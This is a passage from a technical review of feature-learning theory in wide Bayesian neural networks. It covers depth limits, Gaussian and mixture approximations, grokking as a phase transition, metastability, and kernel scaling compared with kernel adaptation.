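The effect of the depth-to-width ratio can be calculated exactly for random linear networks. The self-similarity of an input in layer $L$ is a product of $L$ independent factors, each with mean 1 and variance $2/N$. For large $N$ the logarithm of the product is nearly Gaussian with mean $-L/N$ and variance $2L/N$. With ten layers of width 1000, the self-similarity has a standard deviation across networks of 14 per cent of its mean, and its typical value is 1 per cent below the mean. When depth equals width, the standard deviation is 2.5 times the mean and the typical value is only 0.37 times the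 mean, so the average kernel describes hardly any individual network. Non-linear networks near the critical point accumulate noise in the same way, while in the ordered phase the noise from lower layers dies out and depth matters less.

With training, the number of examples $P$ also matters. In a linear network, the average inverse kernel in layer $l$ is $(1-P/N)^{-l}$ times its infinite-width value. This factor stays near 1 in the top layer only if $PL\ll N$. At width 1000 with 50 examples, it is 1.1 after two layers, 1.7 after ten and 13 after fifty, although depth over width is only 0.05 at fifty layers.

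The mean-kernel equations inherit this problem. The following table shows how much they underestimate the error signal that remains after training, compared with Li and Sompolinsky's solution, for the earlier linear example with $P/N=0.5$ at several depths.

| Hidden layers | $\chi=1$ | $\chi=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 62% | 36% |

Making the output smaller nearly removes the error in a network with one hidden layer but leaves more than half of it in a network with ten. Much of the error remains in the deep network because the amplification is spread over its layers. Each layer changes by only a modest factor, so the correction of order $P/N$ in each layer is still significant compared with that change.

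A network that violates the depth condition may still have a different simple description. Helias and colleagues cite Hanin and Zlokapa's exact solution for linear networks of any width and depth. It shows that an infinitely deep linear network with an ordinary prior has the same posterior as a shallow network whose prior was tuned to the data.

There is less evidence for the depth condition in trained non-linear networks. Seroussi and colleagues solved their equations for a network with two hidden layers. For their five-layer convolutional network, they measured pre-activation statistics but did not solve the equations, so neither test shows at what depth the theory breaks down.

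### The regimes

The table summarizes what the conditions allow for networks of moderate depth. All rows except the last are for fully connected networks. The entries for large $P$ are based on exact solutions for linear networks, and on approximations and simulations for the others.

| Regime | Feature-learning scale | What the mean kernel justifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ fixed, $N\to\infty$, standard scaling | vanishes as $1/N$ | mean and variance of the predictions, with the untrained kernel; an expansion in $1/N$ also works if $P\ll N$ | feature learning, which is absent in the limit |
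| $P$ fixed, $N\to\infty$, mean-field scaling with $\chi\propto N$ | stays finite | the adapted kernels and the mean prediction | the small remaining spread between trained networks |
| $P\propto N$, standard scaling | can be of order one | a rough estimate of the kernel along the targets | corrections of order $P/N$ to the error signal, and the variance of the predictions; both need the fluctuations |
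| $P\propto N$, mean-field scaling | of order one | the kernel along the targets and the mean prediction | the whole kernel matrix of a single network, and the variance of the predictions |
| convolutional, standard scaling, $P\ll CN_w$ | can be of order one | the adapted weights and the mean prediction | accuracy when patches are strongly correlated or too few |

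## Layers that are not Gaussian and networks with several solutions

Mean-field decoupling turns a trained network into a collection of independent neurons. In a non-linear layer, each neuron's distribution is a Gaussian prior times a factor that depends on the activations $\phi(h)$. Averages over such a distribution rarely have a closed form, so calculating the mean kernel takes a further approximation. The mean kernel must also resemble the kernel of a typical trained network, and it may not, even if the calculation is exact. If training can end in two very different solutions, the mean kernel lies between their kernels and may be far from that of any trained network.

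### The closest Gaussian

Seroussi and colleagues replace the neuron's distribution with the Gaussian $\mathcal N(0,K)$ that is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the *variational Gaussian approximation*. Up to a constant, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(Q^{-1}K\big)-\tfrac12\ln\det K+\tfrac12\sum_{\mu,\nu}A_{\mu\nu}\,\big\langle\phi(h_\mu)\phi(h_\nu)\big\rangle_K,$$

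where $Q$ is the activation kernel of the layer below, $A$ is the feedback from above, and the average runs over Gaussian pre-activations with covariance $K$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$K^{-1}=Q^{-1}+\sum_{\mu,\nu}A_{\mu\nu}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial K}\big\langle\phi(h_\mu)\phi(h_\nu)\big\rangle_K.$$

The equations of state for $K$ come from this method. Every average in it is over Gaussian variables, so the arcsine formula applies. Atomic and nuclear physicists use a similar method, called Hartree–Fock, for particles that all interact with one another.

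The approximation works when many directions contribute to the feedback. Each activation $\phi(h_\mu)$ can be split into a part proportional to $h_\mu$ and a remainder. The proportional parts alone would leave the distribution Gaussian. The remainders make it non-Gaussian, but they are almost unrelated on two weakly similar inputs. For 1600 random inputs with self-similarity 1, a typical similarity might be $1/\sqrt{1600}=0.025$. In the arcsine formula, the first non-linear term is then less than a ten-thousandth of the linear one. Summed over many examples, the linear parts reinforce one another and the remainders mostly cancel.

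Seroussi and colleagues check this for activation functions that are powers of $h$, assuming that similarities between different inputs are of order $1/\sqrt P$. They expand the covariance in the feedback and find that the terms a Gaussian can reproduce are about $\sqrt P$ times larger than the others. The assumption suits random inputs better than photographs, which can be very similar to one another. If a single eigenvector dominates the kernel, the remainders do not cancel.

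For the error function, the approximating Gaussian has mean zero because $h$ and $-h$ are equally likely. The ReLU lacks this symmetry, so its approximation needs a mean as well as a covariance. The zero mean for the error function also assumes that trained networks preserve the symmetry. Each network could instead settle on one sign, which physicists call *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. Seroussi and colleagues leave this possibility open.

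### Measurements on trained networks

In their three-layer convolutional network, both hidden layers learned a lot about the teacher while staying close to Gaussian. The first-layer weights had a variance of 0.254 along the teacher's weight vector and 0.039 along random directions, yet a histogram of the weights in the teacher's direction, pooled over channels and 98 trained networks, was almost perfectly Gaussian. In the second hidden layer, the variance was 64.4 along the teacher's pre-activations and 2.3 along those of random teachers, and the histogram was again Gaussian.

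Myrtle-5, the five-layer network in which Seroussi and colleagues measured correlations of mostly around 0.001, is a harder case because it has ReLU activations and was trained on photographs. They projected each layer's pre-activations onto the eigenvectors of their covariance. In layers three and four, the projections were close to Gaussian. In layers one and two, the projection onto the leading eigenvector was not Gaussian, with deviations that included several peaks and heavy tails, but projections onto the tenth eigenvector were more Gaussian. They expected this pattern because a few widely spaced eigenvalues dominate the kernels of the lower layers. The network therefore appears to satisfy the decoupling throughout, but the Gaussian approximation only in its upper half.

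The histograms combine all the channels of 234 networks, so they do not show where the extra peaks come from. The peaks could reflect channels with different roles inside every network, or networks that ended in different states. The average kernel would be unrepresentative only in the second case. A single long run would not easily distinguish the two, because in these deeper networks the first layer could take a million or more passes through the data to forget its previous state, compared with about a thousand for the readout.

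### One direction as large as all the others

The two-layer convolutional network with error-function neurons shows exactly where the Gaussian approximation fails. Let $w$ be the weight vector of one channel, with $S$ entries of prior variance $1/S$, and let $u$ be its component along the teacher's direction. Seroussi and colleagues find that the feedback from the targets raises the log probability of $w$ by an amount proportional to

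$$\frac{u^2}{1+2|w|^2}.$$

The numerator alone would keep the distribution Gaussian. The denominator appears because the error function saturates, and it is harmless if $|w|^2$ is nearly the same for every channel. With 64 weights, $|w|^2$ has mean 1 and varies by about 18 per cent, so one can replace it with its mean.

This works as long as no single weight direction contributes much to the length. In the three-layer network, the variance along the teacher's direction was 0.254, while the other 49 directions together contributed about 1.9. But suppose that $u^2$ becomes comparable to the sum of all the other squared weights, which we hold at 1. Then $|w|^2=1+u^2$ changes greatly with $u$, and

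$$p(u)\propto\exp\Big[-\frac S2\,u^2\Big(1-\frac{3s}{3+2u^2}\Big)\Big].$$

For small $u$ the distribution is a Gaussian with variance $1/(S(1-s))$, where $s$ is the feature-learning scale. At $s=1$ this variance diverges, but the actual distribution remains well behaved and splits into two peaks.

For $S=50$ and $s=2.78$, the peaks are at $u=+1$ and $u=-1$, each with a width of about 0.11. The density at $u=0$ is about $e^{17}$ times lower than at the peaks. Replacing $|w|^2$ with its mean, even with the growth of $u$ included, gives a single Gaussian with variance 2.7, whereas the true variance is about 1. This Gaussian also peaks at zero, where there are practically no channels.

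The kernel can still be replaced by its mean, because it is still an average over many independent channels, half of them near $+1$ and half near $-1$. Calculating that mean requires a mixture of two Gaussians instead of one.

### Grokking and layers with two kinds of neuron

Some networks fit their training examples early but only much later predict new ones correctly, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel relate it to first-order phase transitions, such as melting, in which two distinct states compete and can coexist.

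The one-neuron calculation shows how such competition can arise. Replace the linear target with a cubic one, $g^3-3g$, where $g$ is the input's component along the teacher's direction. The correlation between an error-function neuron and this target grows as $u^3$, so a neuron with a small $u$ has almost no incentive to align. With the other weights again held at a squared length of 1,

$$p(u)\propto\exp\Big[-\frac S2u^2+\frac{B\,u^6}{(3+2u^2)^3}\Big],$$

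where $B$ measures the pull of the remaining training errors. The peak at $u=0$ never disappears. At $S=50$ and $B=2025$, two more peaks of equal height stand at $u=\pm1.73$, and the density between them and the centre drops by a factor of about 12,000. Roughly 63 per cent of the neurons are then aligned with the teacher and the rest ignore it. If $B$ falls by 5 per cent, the aligned share drops to about 5 per cent. If $B$ rises by 5 per cent, the share reaches about 99 per cent.

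In a network, $B$ depends on the neurons. As more of them align, the training errors shrink and the pull weakens, which can hold the layer at the point where both groups coexist. Similarly, a glass of ice water stays at 0 °C because added heat melts ice instead of raising the temperature.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analyse two non-linear networks, each with two trainable layers, and determine the location of the transition analytically for one of them. During grokking, the pre-activations follow a mixture of Gaussians, which they compare to the mixed phase of a first-order transition. Afterwards, all the weights have specialised to the teacher. The order parameters of such a layer include the share, centre and covariance of each group $k$, and the kernel is the weighted sum

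$$\bar Q=\sum_k\pi_k\,\big\langle\phi(h)\phi(h)^{\top}\big\rangle_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of neurons in group $k$.

The barrier between the groups would also explain the delay, since noisy training takes a long time to carry a neuron across a region of very low probability. But a delay can have other causes. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies gradient descent on a task in which a hidden direction affects the targets only through the square of the input's component along it. The network at first only overfits, then finds the direction after a time of order $\log d$. This time is expected if the overlap with the hidden direction is of order $1/\sqrt d$ at a random start and grows exponentially.

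The theory predicts a threshold at about 6.0 examples per input dimension. In simulations with 5000 dimensions, the network never found the direction at a ratio of 5. At 15 it found the direction after a visible delay, and at 50 it learned quickly with hardly any gap between training and test performance. The delay lengthens as the ratio approaches the threshold from above, so a long delay is not enough to show that two states compete. A better test is to also start a network at the teacher's weights. If it stays there while networks with random starts remain unaligned, both states are stable, as Barbier and colleagues found for some ReLU networks.

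### A handful of specialised neurons

A mixture gives a stable kernel only if each group has many members. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* studies a network of 512 ReLU neurons whose target is the product of four out of 35 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Below a critical number of examples, the output has no overlap with the target. Above it, the overlap rises sharply, whereas in the infinite-width Gaussian process it grows smoothly from the start. Only 9 of the 512 neurons become strongly correlated with the target, so this group may be too small to give a stable kernel.

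The basic version of the model estimates reasonably well where learning starts but predicts a much too high test error afterwards. It draws all neurons from one distribution that allows only weak alignment, so it misses the specialists. The paper traces them to a self-reinforcing process. A neuron that happens to be better aligned receives a larger gradient and grows. Its growth reduces the errors that drive the other neurons, which weight decay then shrinks.

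The paper describes the onset as abrupt, but its formulas suggest a continuous transition. For unlimited data, it derives a critical noise level just below which there is exactly one solution with a non-zero overlap, and this overlap grows from zero. However, the derivation assumes that all neurons share a single, optimally aligned weight vector, so it could not describe a layer in which only some neurons align, and it does not rule out a first-order transition in the real network.

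A small extension repairs most of the discrepancy. Each input coordinate $j$ gets a weight variance of its own, $1/\rho_j$, with

$$\rho_j=\frac{\alpha_0+\frac N2}{\frac{\alpha_0}{d}+\frac N2\langle w_j^2\rangle},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a small constant that sets how closely the variances stay to their initial value. If the weights on a relevant coordinate grow, $\rho_j$ falls, the penalty on those weights weakens, and they grow further. These $d$ variances become additional order parameters alongside the mean output. The extended model closely matches the test error of trained networks across sample sizes and noise levels. For targets of this type it also removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the critical noise variance, about 6 in this task, provided that the relevant coordinates already have a slight advantage.

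The repair suits tasks in which only a few input coordinates matter. With Gaussian inputs, a fully connected network learns a hidden direction equally well whatever its orientation, because its prior is the same in all directions. A model with a separate variance for each coordinate loses that symmetry and gains little when the hidden direction involves all coordinates equally. The paper notes that the mechanism may suit sparse tasks best.

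The specialists also affect how much the kernel varies between networks. If each of 512 neurons specialised independently of the others, and 9 did so on average, the number of specialists would vary by about 3 from one network to the next. The part of the kernel that encodes the target would then vary by about a third, even though the layer is wide. The true variation may be smaller, because each specialist reduces the errors that would cause another neuron to specialise, an effect that a theory of independent neurons leaves out.

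*Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2025) studies how neurons encode classes in wide Bayesian networks in the feature-learning regime, and finds that the code depends on the activation function. In linear networks the code is analog, meaning that neurons respond to the classes with graded strengths. In non-linear networks, spontaneous symmetry breaking leads to a redundant or a sparse code. Sigmoidal networks develop a redundant code, in which many neurons share each of a few response patterns, while ReLU networks develop a sparse code, in which a few neurons carry the information.

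The broken symmetry is the one between neurons. The posterior is unchanged when neurons are exchanged, so averaging over all trained networks gives every neuron the same role, although the roles are fixed in any single network. Exchanging two neurons also leaves the kernel unchanged, so this averaging does not distort it. With a redundant code, a mixture with one component per response pattern can replace the single Gaussian, and the kernel still fluctuates little.

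In a sparse code, a few neurons have activations of order $\sqrt N$. Each contributes a term of order one to the kernel, as much as all the ordinary neurons together, so averaging over the layer no longer suppresses the kernel's fluctuations. The theory then has to keep these few neurons as separate variables and average only over the rest.

### Deep networks with several states

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* reports metastability in networks with more than five hidden layers, an effect it describes as previously unreported. A system can stay in a *metastable* state for a long time even though another state is more probable. The paper discusses this effect together with discrepancies between its theory and sampled networks that appear when both the depth and the number of examples are large.

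Depth can create several states even in a linear network. Let training multiply the kernel along the targets by the same factor $r$ in each of $L$ layers. For $\chi=1$, the mean-kernel theory then gives a log posterior probability of

$$-\frac{NL}{2}\big(r-1-\ln r\big)-\frac{P}{2(\lambda r^L+T)},$$

up to a constant and smaller terms. As in the one-layer example, $\lambda$ is the input kernel's eigenvalue along the targets, and the two terms weigh an unusual kernel against a better fit. With one hidden layer there is always a single peak. With two or more there can be two, because a small change in $r$ hardly improves the fit until $\lambda r^L$ becomes comparable to the noise.

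Take six layers of width 200, 100 examples, $T=0.1$ and a weak signal with $\lambda=0.001$.

| | Growth per layer, $r$ | Eigenvalue in the top layer | Share of the target learned | Log posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost untrained state | 1.07 | 0.0015 | 1.5% | −494 |
| Barrier | 1.58 | 0.015 | 13% | −506 |
| Trained state | 2.24 | 0.125 | 55% | −481 |

The trained state is more probable by a factor of about $e^{13}$, but a network that starts from random weights first has to cross a barrier that lowers its probability by a factor of $e^{12}$. If half of all runs ended in each state, the average eigenvalue would be 0.063, which describes neither group of runs. Widening the layers makes this worse if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, because all the log probabilities grow with $N$. At width 2000 the barrier would be ten times as high, so the kernel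 would fluctuate very little within each state and almost never move between them. The calculation ignores fluctuations of order $P/N$, and the metastability in the 2026 experiments may have a different origin.

This barrier arises mainly because intermediate kernels are rare among random networks and do not yet improve the fit enough to offset their rarity. A rugged loss has little to do with it. Ringel and colleagues mention such entropy barriers as a possible obstacle to equilibrium, along with slow diffusion among solutions that fit the data almost equally well.

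The mean-kernel equations are also harder to solve when there are several states. One method, which Seroussi and colleagues also used for their two-layer convolutional network, solves the equations for a wide network and then for successively narrower ones. This follows one solution and can miss another that is not connected to it. Seroussi and colleagues list guarantees that a solution exists and is unique as an open problem.

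When there are several solutions, each has its own set of kernels and its own posterior probability. The exact Bayesian prediction is the average of the solutions' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A training run of limited length samples only the solutions it reaches, so its prediction also depends on the initial weights.

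## One scale factor per layer or a full kernel

Solving for a full kernel in each layer is laborious, even when the solution is unique, because each kernel has $P\times P$ entries. *Kernel scaling* takes much less computation. It keeps the infinite-width kernel and lets training change only its overall size, through one factor per layer. *Kernel adaptation*, the approach of the self-consistent equations, lets every entry change. Helias and colleagues describe these as the two favoured views of feature learning in Bayesian networks. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, rescaling leads to generalisation like that of a Gaussian process, while adaptation changes the kernel in directions that depend on the data.

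### How a sum over inputs leaves one number

Take a network with one hidden layer, readout weights of variance $1/(\chi N)$ and noise of variance $T/\chi$. In the action of this network, the auxiliary field $t$ meets the hidden layer only in the term $\frac1{2\chi}t^{\top}Qt$. Since $Q$ is an average over neurons, this term is a sum of squares:

$$\frac1{2\chi}\,t^{\top}Q\,t=\frac1{2\chi N}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i^2,\qquad z_i=\sum_{\mu=1}^P t_\mu\,\phi\big(h_i(x_\mu)\big).$$

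Each $z_i$ is the sum of one neuron's activations on all the training inputs, weighted by $t_\mu$. The assumption behind kernel scaling is that $z_i$ is Gaussian when the hidden weights are random. This holds exactly in a linear network, because $z_i$ is then a weighted sum of Gaussian pre-activations. In a non-linear network, it relies on a central-limit argument over inputs instead of neurons, which requires many terms that depend only weakly on one another.

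Let $Q_\infty$ be the infinite-width activation kernel. The variance of $z_i$ is $C=t^{\top}Q_\infty t$, and averaging over the $N$ independent neurons gives

$$\Big\langle e^{-z^2/2\chi N}\Big\rangle^{N}=\Big(1+\frac{C}{\chi N}\Big)^{-N/2}=\int dq\;p(q)\,e^{-qC/2\chi},\qquad p(q)\propto q^{N/2-1}e^{-Nq/2}.$$

The last step is an identity. The variable $q$ is distributed as the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussian variables, so in random networks it is close to 1. For a given $q$, the exponent is quadratic in $t$, so the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $\frac q\chi Q_\infty$. The hidden layer therefore affects the outputs only through the scalar $q$, which multiplies the infinite-width kernel.

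The data then select a value of $q$. Its log posterior probability is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac N2\big(q-\ln q\big)-\frac12\ln\det\big(qQ_\infty+TI\big)-\frac\chi2\,y^{\top}\big(qQ_\infty+TI\big)^{-1}y.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives, with $\delta=(qQ_\infty+TI)^{-1}y$,

$$N\Big(1-\frac1q\Big)=\chi\,\delta^{\top}Q_\infty\,\delta-\mathrm{Tr}\big[Q_\infty(qQ_\infty+TI)^{-1}\big].$$

Errors that remain after training push $q$ up, and the trace pushes it down. At $T\to0$ the trace equals $P/q$, and the equation becomes

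$$q=1-\frac PN+\chi\,\frac PN\,\frac Mq,\qquad M=\frac1P\,y^{\top}Q_\infty^{-1}y.$$

$M$ measures how unusual the targets would be as outputs of a random network. It is about 1 if they look like a typical draw from the infinite-width network with $\chi=1$, and larger if they vary in directions that are unlikely under the kernel. For the linear network of width 1000 with 500 examples, $M=4$ and the formula gives a factor of 1.69, which matches Li and Sompolinsky's theory.

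### What the factor changes

Multiplying the kernel by $q$ at fixed noise $T$ gives the same mean prediction as leaving the kernel unchanged and dividing the noise by $q$. As $T\to0$, $q$ affects only the variance, as in linear networks. In a theory with one scale factor, the mean prediction can therefore improve only through a change in the effective noise level.

Ringel and colleagues also calculate that large targets enlarge the kernel, but not by enough for the typical output to reach the size of the targets. If the targets become ten times larger, the scale factor $q$ eventually grows about tenfold. Since $q$ multiplies a variance, the typical output grows only by a factor of about 3.2.

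With $L$ hidden layers of equal width, each layer contributes the same factor, and the kernel as a whole is multiplied by $q^L$. At $T\to0$ the equation for $q$ becomes

$$q^L\Big(q+\frac PN-1\Big)=\chi\,\frac PN\,M,$$

with $M$ now computed from the infinite-width kernel of the top layer. For $\chi=1$ the total factor $q^L$ takes these values:

| | $P/N=0.5$, one layer | $P/N=0.5$, five layers | $P/N=2$, one layer | $P/N=2$, five layers |
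|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M=0.25$ | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| $M=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $M=4$ | 1.69 | 2.76 | 2.37 | 3.50 |

As $P/N$ grows, the total factor approaches $M$, at smaller $P/N$ in deeper networks. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* finds that the change occurs around $P/N\approx1/L$. A finite-width network then generalises better than the infinite-width one if $M<1$, because its predictions vary less, and worse if $M>1$.

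### From linear to non-linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky derived this kind of theory for deep linear networks by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting at the readout. For ReLU networks, they proposed replacing the linear kernel in the result with the ReLU kernel, because the ReLU, like a linear function, satisfies $\phi(cx)=c\,\phi(x)$ for $c>0$. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, this worked surprisingly well for around a hundred examples and fewer than five layers.

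In 2023 Pacelli and colleagues extended the approach to general activation functions by assuming that $z_i$ is Gaussian. They justified this assumption informally with the Breuer–Major theorems, which are central limit theorems for sums of non-linear functions of correlated Gaussian variables. Their argument covered networks with one hidden layer. Neither group had a principled reason why a single factor per layer should be enough for deeper networks.

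### Why the two choices agree for linear networks

Helias and colleagues credit Rubin, Fischer and colleagues with unifying rescaling and adaptation, two seemingly incompatible accounts of what a layer does. For a linear network with one hidden layer and strong mean-field scaling, a short calculation shows how the two fit together.

In the mean-kernel equations, each hidden neuron has a Gaussian weight vector $w$ whose inverse covariance is the prior value $dI$ minus a term from the training errors. For large $\chi$ only the leading feedback matters, so the covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

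$$\Sigma^{-1}=d\,I-\frac\chi N\,gg^{\top},\qquad g=\sum_\mu\delta_\mu x_\mu.$$

The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of low rank. Here the change has rank one, and the identity yields

$$\Sigma=\frac1d\,I+\frac{\chi}{N(1-s)}\,\frac{gg^{\top}}{d^2},\qquad s=\frac{\chi}{N}\,\frac{|g|^2}{d}.$$

The number $s$ is the feature-learning scale. Write $C(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$ for the untrained kernel and $m(x)=\sum_\mu C(x,x_\mu)\delta_\mu$. The adapted kernel $x^{\top}\Sigma x'$ is then

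$$K(x,x')=C(x,x')+\frac{\chi}{N(1-s)}\,m(x)\,m(x').$$

Gaussian process regression with this kernel predicts $\bar f(x)=\sum_\mu K(x,x_\mu)\delta_\mu$. Because $\sum_\mu m(x_\mu)\delta_\mu=\delta^{\top}C\delta=sN/\chi$,

$$\bar f(x)=m(x)\Big(1+\frac{s}{1-s}\Big)=\frac{1}{1-s}\sum_\mu C(x,x_\mu)\,\delta_\mu.$$

This is the prediction of regression with the *untrained* kernel rescaled by $q=1/(1-s)$. On the training inputs $y-\bar f=T\delta$, so $\delta=(qC+TI)^{-1}y$, as this regression requires. The definition of $s$ gives $N(1-1/q)=\chi\,\delta^{\top}C\delta$, which is the kernel-scaling equation for $q$ without its trace term. That term is at most $P/q$ and is negligible when $\chi$ is large.

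The reason is that training adds only one feature to the kernel, the network's own average prediction, since $m(x)=(1-s)\bar f(x)$. A kernel with that feature added gives the same mean prediction as the old kernel multiplied by a larger factor. In the linear network with 500 examples and $\chi=1$, the mean-kernel equations double the kernel along the targets and leave the other 499 directions unchanged, while the corresponding rescaling doubles it in all 500. Both give the same average prediction, but the scale factor predicts the variance better because the mean-kernel equations leave out the differences between trained networks.

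A rescaled kernel therefore predicts outputs well even when it describes the layer poorly. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* says that its theory, in contrast to kernel scaling, predicts how kernels adapt to the target in deep non-linear networks. This criticism of kernel scaling is right if the rescaled kernel is read as the similarity table inside the network, because multiplying a table by a constant cannot change its alignment with the targets, and the alignment in sampled networks does change. In the scaling theories, however, the rescaled kernel is an effective kernel, which only has to reproduce the outputs.

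### Targets that are not linear

The agreement fails when the Gaussian assumption for $z_i$ fails, and Ringel and colleagues identify when that happens. Under strong mean-field scaling, $t$ fluctuates little around a value proportional to the training errors, so $z_i$ measures how well a random neuron correlates with those errors.

If the errors are linear in the input, along a direction $w^*$, then for an error-function neuron with weights $w$, $z_i$ is nearly linear in $w$ and nearly Gaussian, because $|w|^2$ hardly varies in high dimension. But linear functions are the easiest for the kernel to learn, so with enough data the network learns the linear part of the target and the remaining errors are of higher degree. A neuron's correlation with a quadratic error is proportional to $(w\cdot w^*)^2$, and with a cubic one to $(w\cdot w^*)^3$. The ratio $\langle z^4\rangle/\langle z^2\rangle^2$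 is 3 for a Gaussian variable, 11.7 for its square and 46 for its cube. A few random neurons therefore correlate with the errors far more strongly than they would under the Gaussian assumption, and training can amplify those neurons. The central limit theorem no longer applies because the terms in the sum over inputs are strongly correlated.

The rescaled kernel pays for this in data. With Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, it treats all directions alike, so it has to spread its weight evenly over all functions of a given degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 independent linear functions, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of each degree-$k$ function is therefore of order $d^{-k}$. The network learns the fraction

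$$\frac{q\lambda_k}{q\lambda_k+\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2/P}$$

of such a component. The effective noise $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ is again $T$ plus a contribution from the unresolved functions, and that contribution also carries the factor $q$. Raising $q$ can at best make $T$ irrelevant, and the component still needs about $d^k$ examples.

A network with an adaptive kernel can use what it learns from the linear part of a target to learn the quadratic part from fewer examples. Suppose the target depends only on the projection $w^*\cdot x$, with a linear and a quadratic component, and the activation function has an even part, as the ReLU does. The network needs about $d$ examples to find the direction $w^*$, and its hidden weights grow along it. The degree-two part of the kernel behaves like $(x^{\top}\Sigma x')^2$, so if the weight variance along $w^*$ grows tenfold, the eigenvalue of the quadratic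 function of $w^*\cdot x$ grows about a hundredfold, while the eigenvalues of functions that do not involve $w^*$ are unchanged. In 100 dimensions, the rough estimate of the number of examples needed for the quadratic component drops from 5,000 to 50, fewer than the 100 or so needed to find the direction. Ringel and colleagues call this *assisted learning*. It is also called staircase learning, because the linear component serves as a step to the quadratic one.

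They cite several studies in which finite networks in mean-field scaling learn quadratic and cubic components with a number of examples proportional to $d$. This step does not occur if the target's linear component is absent or points in an unrelated direction. A target whose quadratic part is spread over all 5,000 functions would also offer no shortcut, because no single direction is worth amplifying.

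### The Equivalent Wishart Ansatz

For networks with several non-linear layers, using one scale factor per layer had little justification until May 2026, when *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* proposed the *Equivalent Wishart Ansatz*. An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, justified by its consequences.

The ansatz starts from the exact chain of kernels, in which each layer's activation kernel is random given the one below. In a linear network every link follows a Wishart distribution, so for any fixed list $t$ the ratio of $t^{\top}Q^{(l)}t$ to $t^{\top}Q^{(l-1)}t$ has the distribution of $q$ above. Non-linear links are not Wishart, but the ansatz treats them as if they were, after one adjustment. Let $\Theta$ be one step of the infinite-width kernel recursion. The paper applies $\Theta$ to $Q^{(l)}$ a total of $L-l$ times, which gives the output kernel that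 $Q^{(l)}$ would produce if all the layers above were infinitely wide. It then assumes that this matrix fluctuates like a Wishart matrix around its mean.

The layers now peel off from the top:

$$t^{\top}Q^{(L)}t=q_L\;t^{\top}\Theta\big(Q^{(L-1)}\big)t=q_Lq_{L-1}\;t^{\top}\Theta^2\big(Q^{(L-2)}\big)t=\dots=\Big(\prod_{l=1}^Lq_l\Big)\,t^{\top}\Theta^L\big(Q^{(0)}\big)t.$$

The last matrix is the infinite-width kernel. The ansatz reduces the network's hidden layers to $L$ independent numbers, and if all layers have the same width, the most probable value under the posterior is the same for each. Finding it is a one-dimensional minimisation, which takes negligible computing time compared with sampling a network. For one hidden layer the ansatz is equivalent to the Gaussian assumption for $z_i$, and for deep ReLU networks it reproduces Li and Sompolinsky's heuristic.

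The ansatz requires only that the ratio behave like $q$ for the lists $t$ that dominate the posterior; the kernel need not be a Wishart matrix. In one of the paper's examples, every pair of inputs has the same similarity. Along the direction in which all inputs count equally, an error-function network cannot produce a large ratio because its activations saturate, whereas the Wishart distribution allows any value, so the ansatz is wrong there at leading order. But this is only one of $P$ directions, and its contribution to the log posterior grows like $\ln P$ while the rest grows like $P$. Simulations with a similarity of 0.5 agreed with the theory even when all the targets lay along this direction.

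A similar argument justifies using the simpler distribution for the ReLU, although its activations have a non-zero mean and strictly require a more complicated one. The mean creates one very large kernel eigenvalue, which suppresses its own effect on the posterior. The paper found differences between the two distributions only at around 50 examples, and they were small.

The paper also tested the assumption on untrained networks by measuring how often the product of the factors is far from 1. In error-function networks with three and five layers, small products were as common as predicted and large products were slightly rarer. ReLU networks deviated more from the prediction, and both very small and very large products were more common than predicted.

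### Learning curves

The main test compared the theory with trained networks, sampled from the posterior of fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer, depths up to about ten, and up to 500 training examples. The tasks were to tell handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST), to tell cars from planes (CIFAR-10), and to reproduce a linear function of 300 Gaussian inputs.

The paper scores the theory with a version of $R^2$ that takes the infinite-width prediction as its baseline. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over the infinite-width theory.

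| Network and task | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| error function, MNIST | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| error function, CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| ReLU, Gaussian inputs | 0.992 | 0.914 |

A score of 0.999 means that the theory's typical relative error is about 3 per cent of the infinite-width theory's error, and 0.914 means about 29 per cent. The scores are a poor measure of absolute accuracy, because the infinite-width theory is far off at these widths and sample sizes. They also don't show whether a fully adaptive kernel would do better, since the paper does not include that comparison.

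The curves are stronger evidence than the scores. In ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs, the infinite-width curve and the ansatz's curve cross at about three layers, and the sampled networks follow the ansatz on both sides of the crossing. A first-order correction proportional to depth cannot cross the infinite-width curve, so the theory must capture more than such a correction. The theory also works with ten classes, where each scale factor becomes a symmetric $10\times10$ matrix with 55 independent entries. For networks of width 250 trained on 500 images of clothing, the predicted test error stayed within 5 per cent of the sampled value at depths from one to five.

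The theory becomes less accurate in two ways when depth and data are both large. On Gaussian inputs at $P/N=2.5$, it deteriorates gradually with depth. For error-function networks the predicted test error is off by at most 5 to 8 per cent, but for ReLU networks the theory starts to break down beyond three layers. The image tasks showed no such drift at the same ratio. On CIFAR-10 at a lower temperature, however, ReLU networks with six or more layers suddenly dropped to much lower training and test errors during sampling. The ansatz describes only the metastable state before this drop. The drop became sharper in larger networks, so it is not a small-size effect, and the paper does not identify its cause.

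### Lower variance or fewer examples

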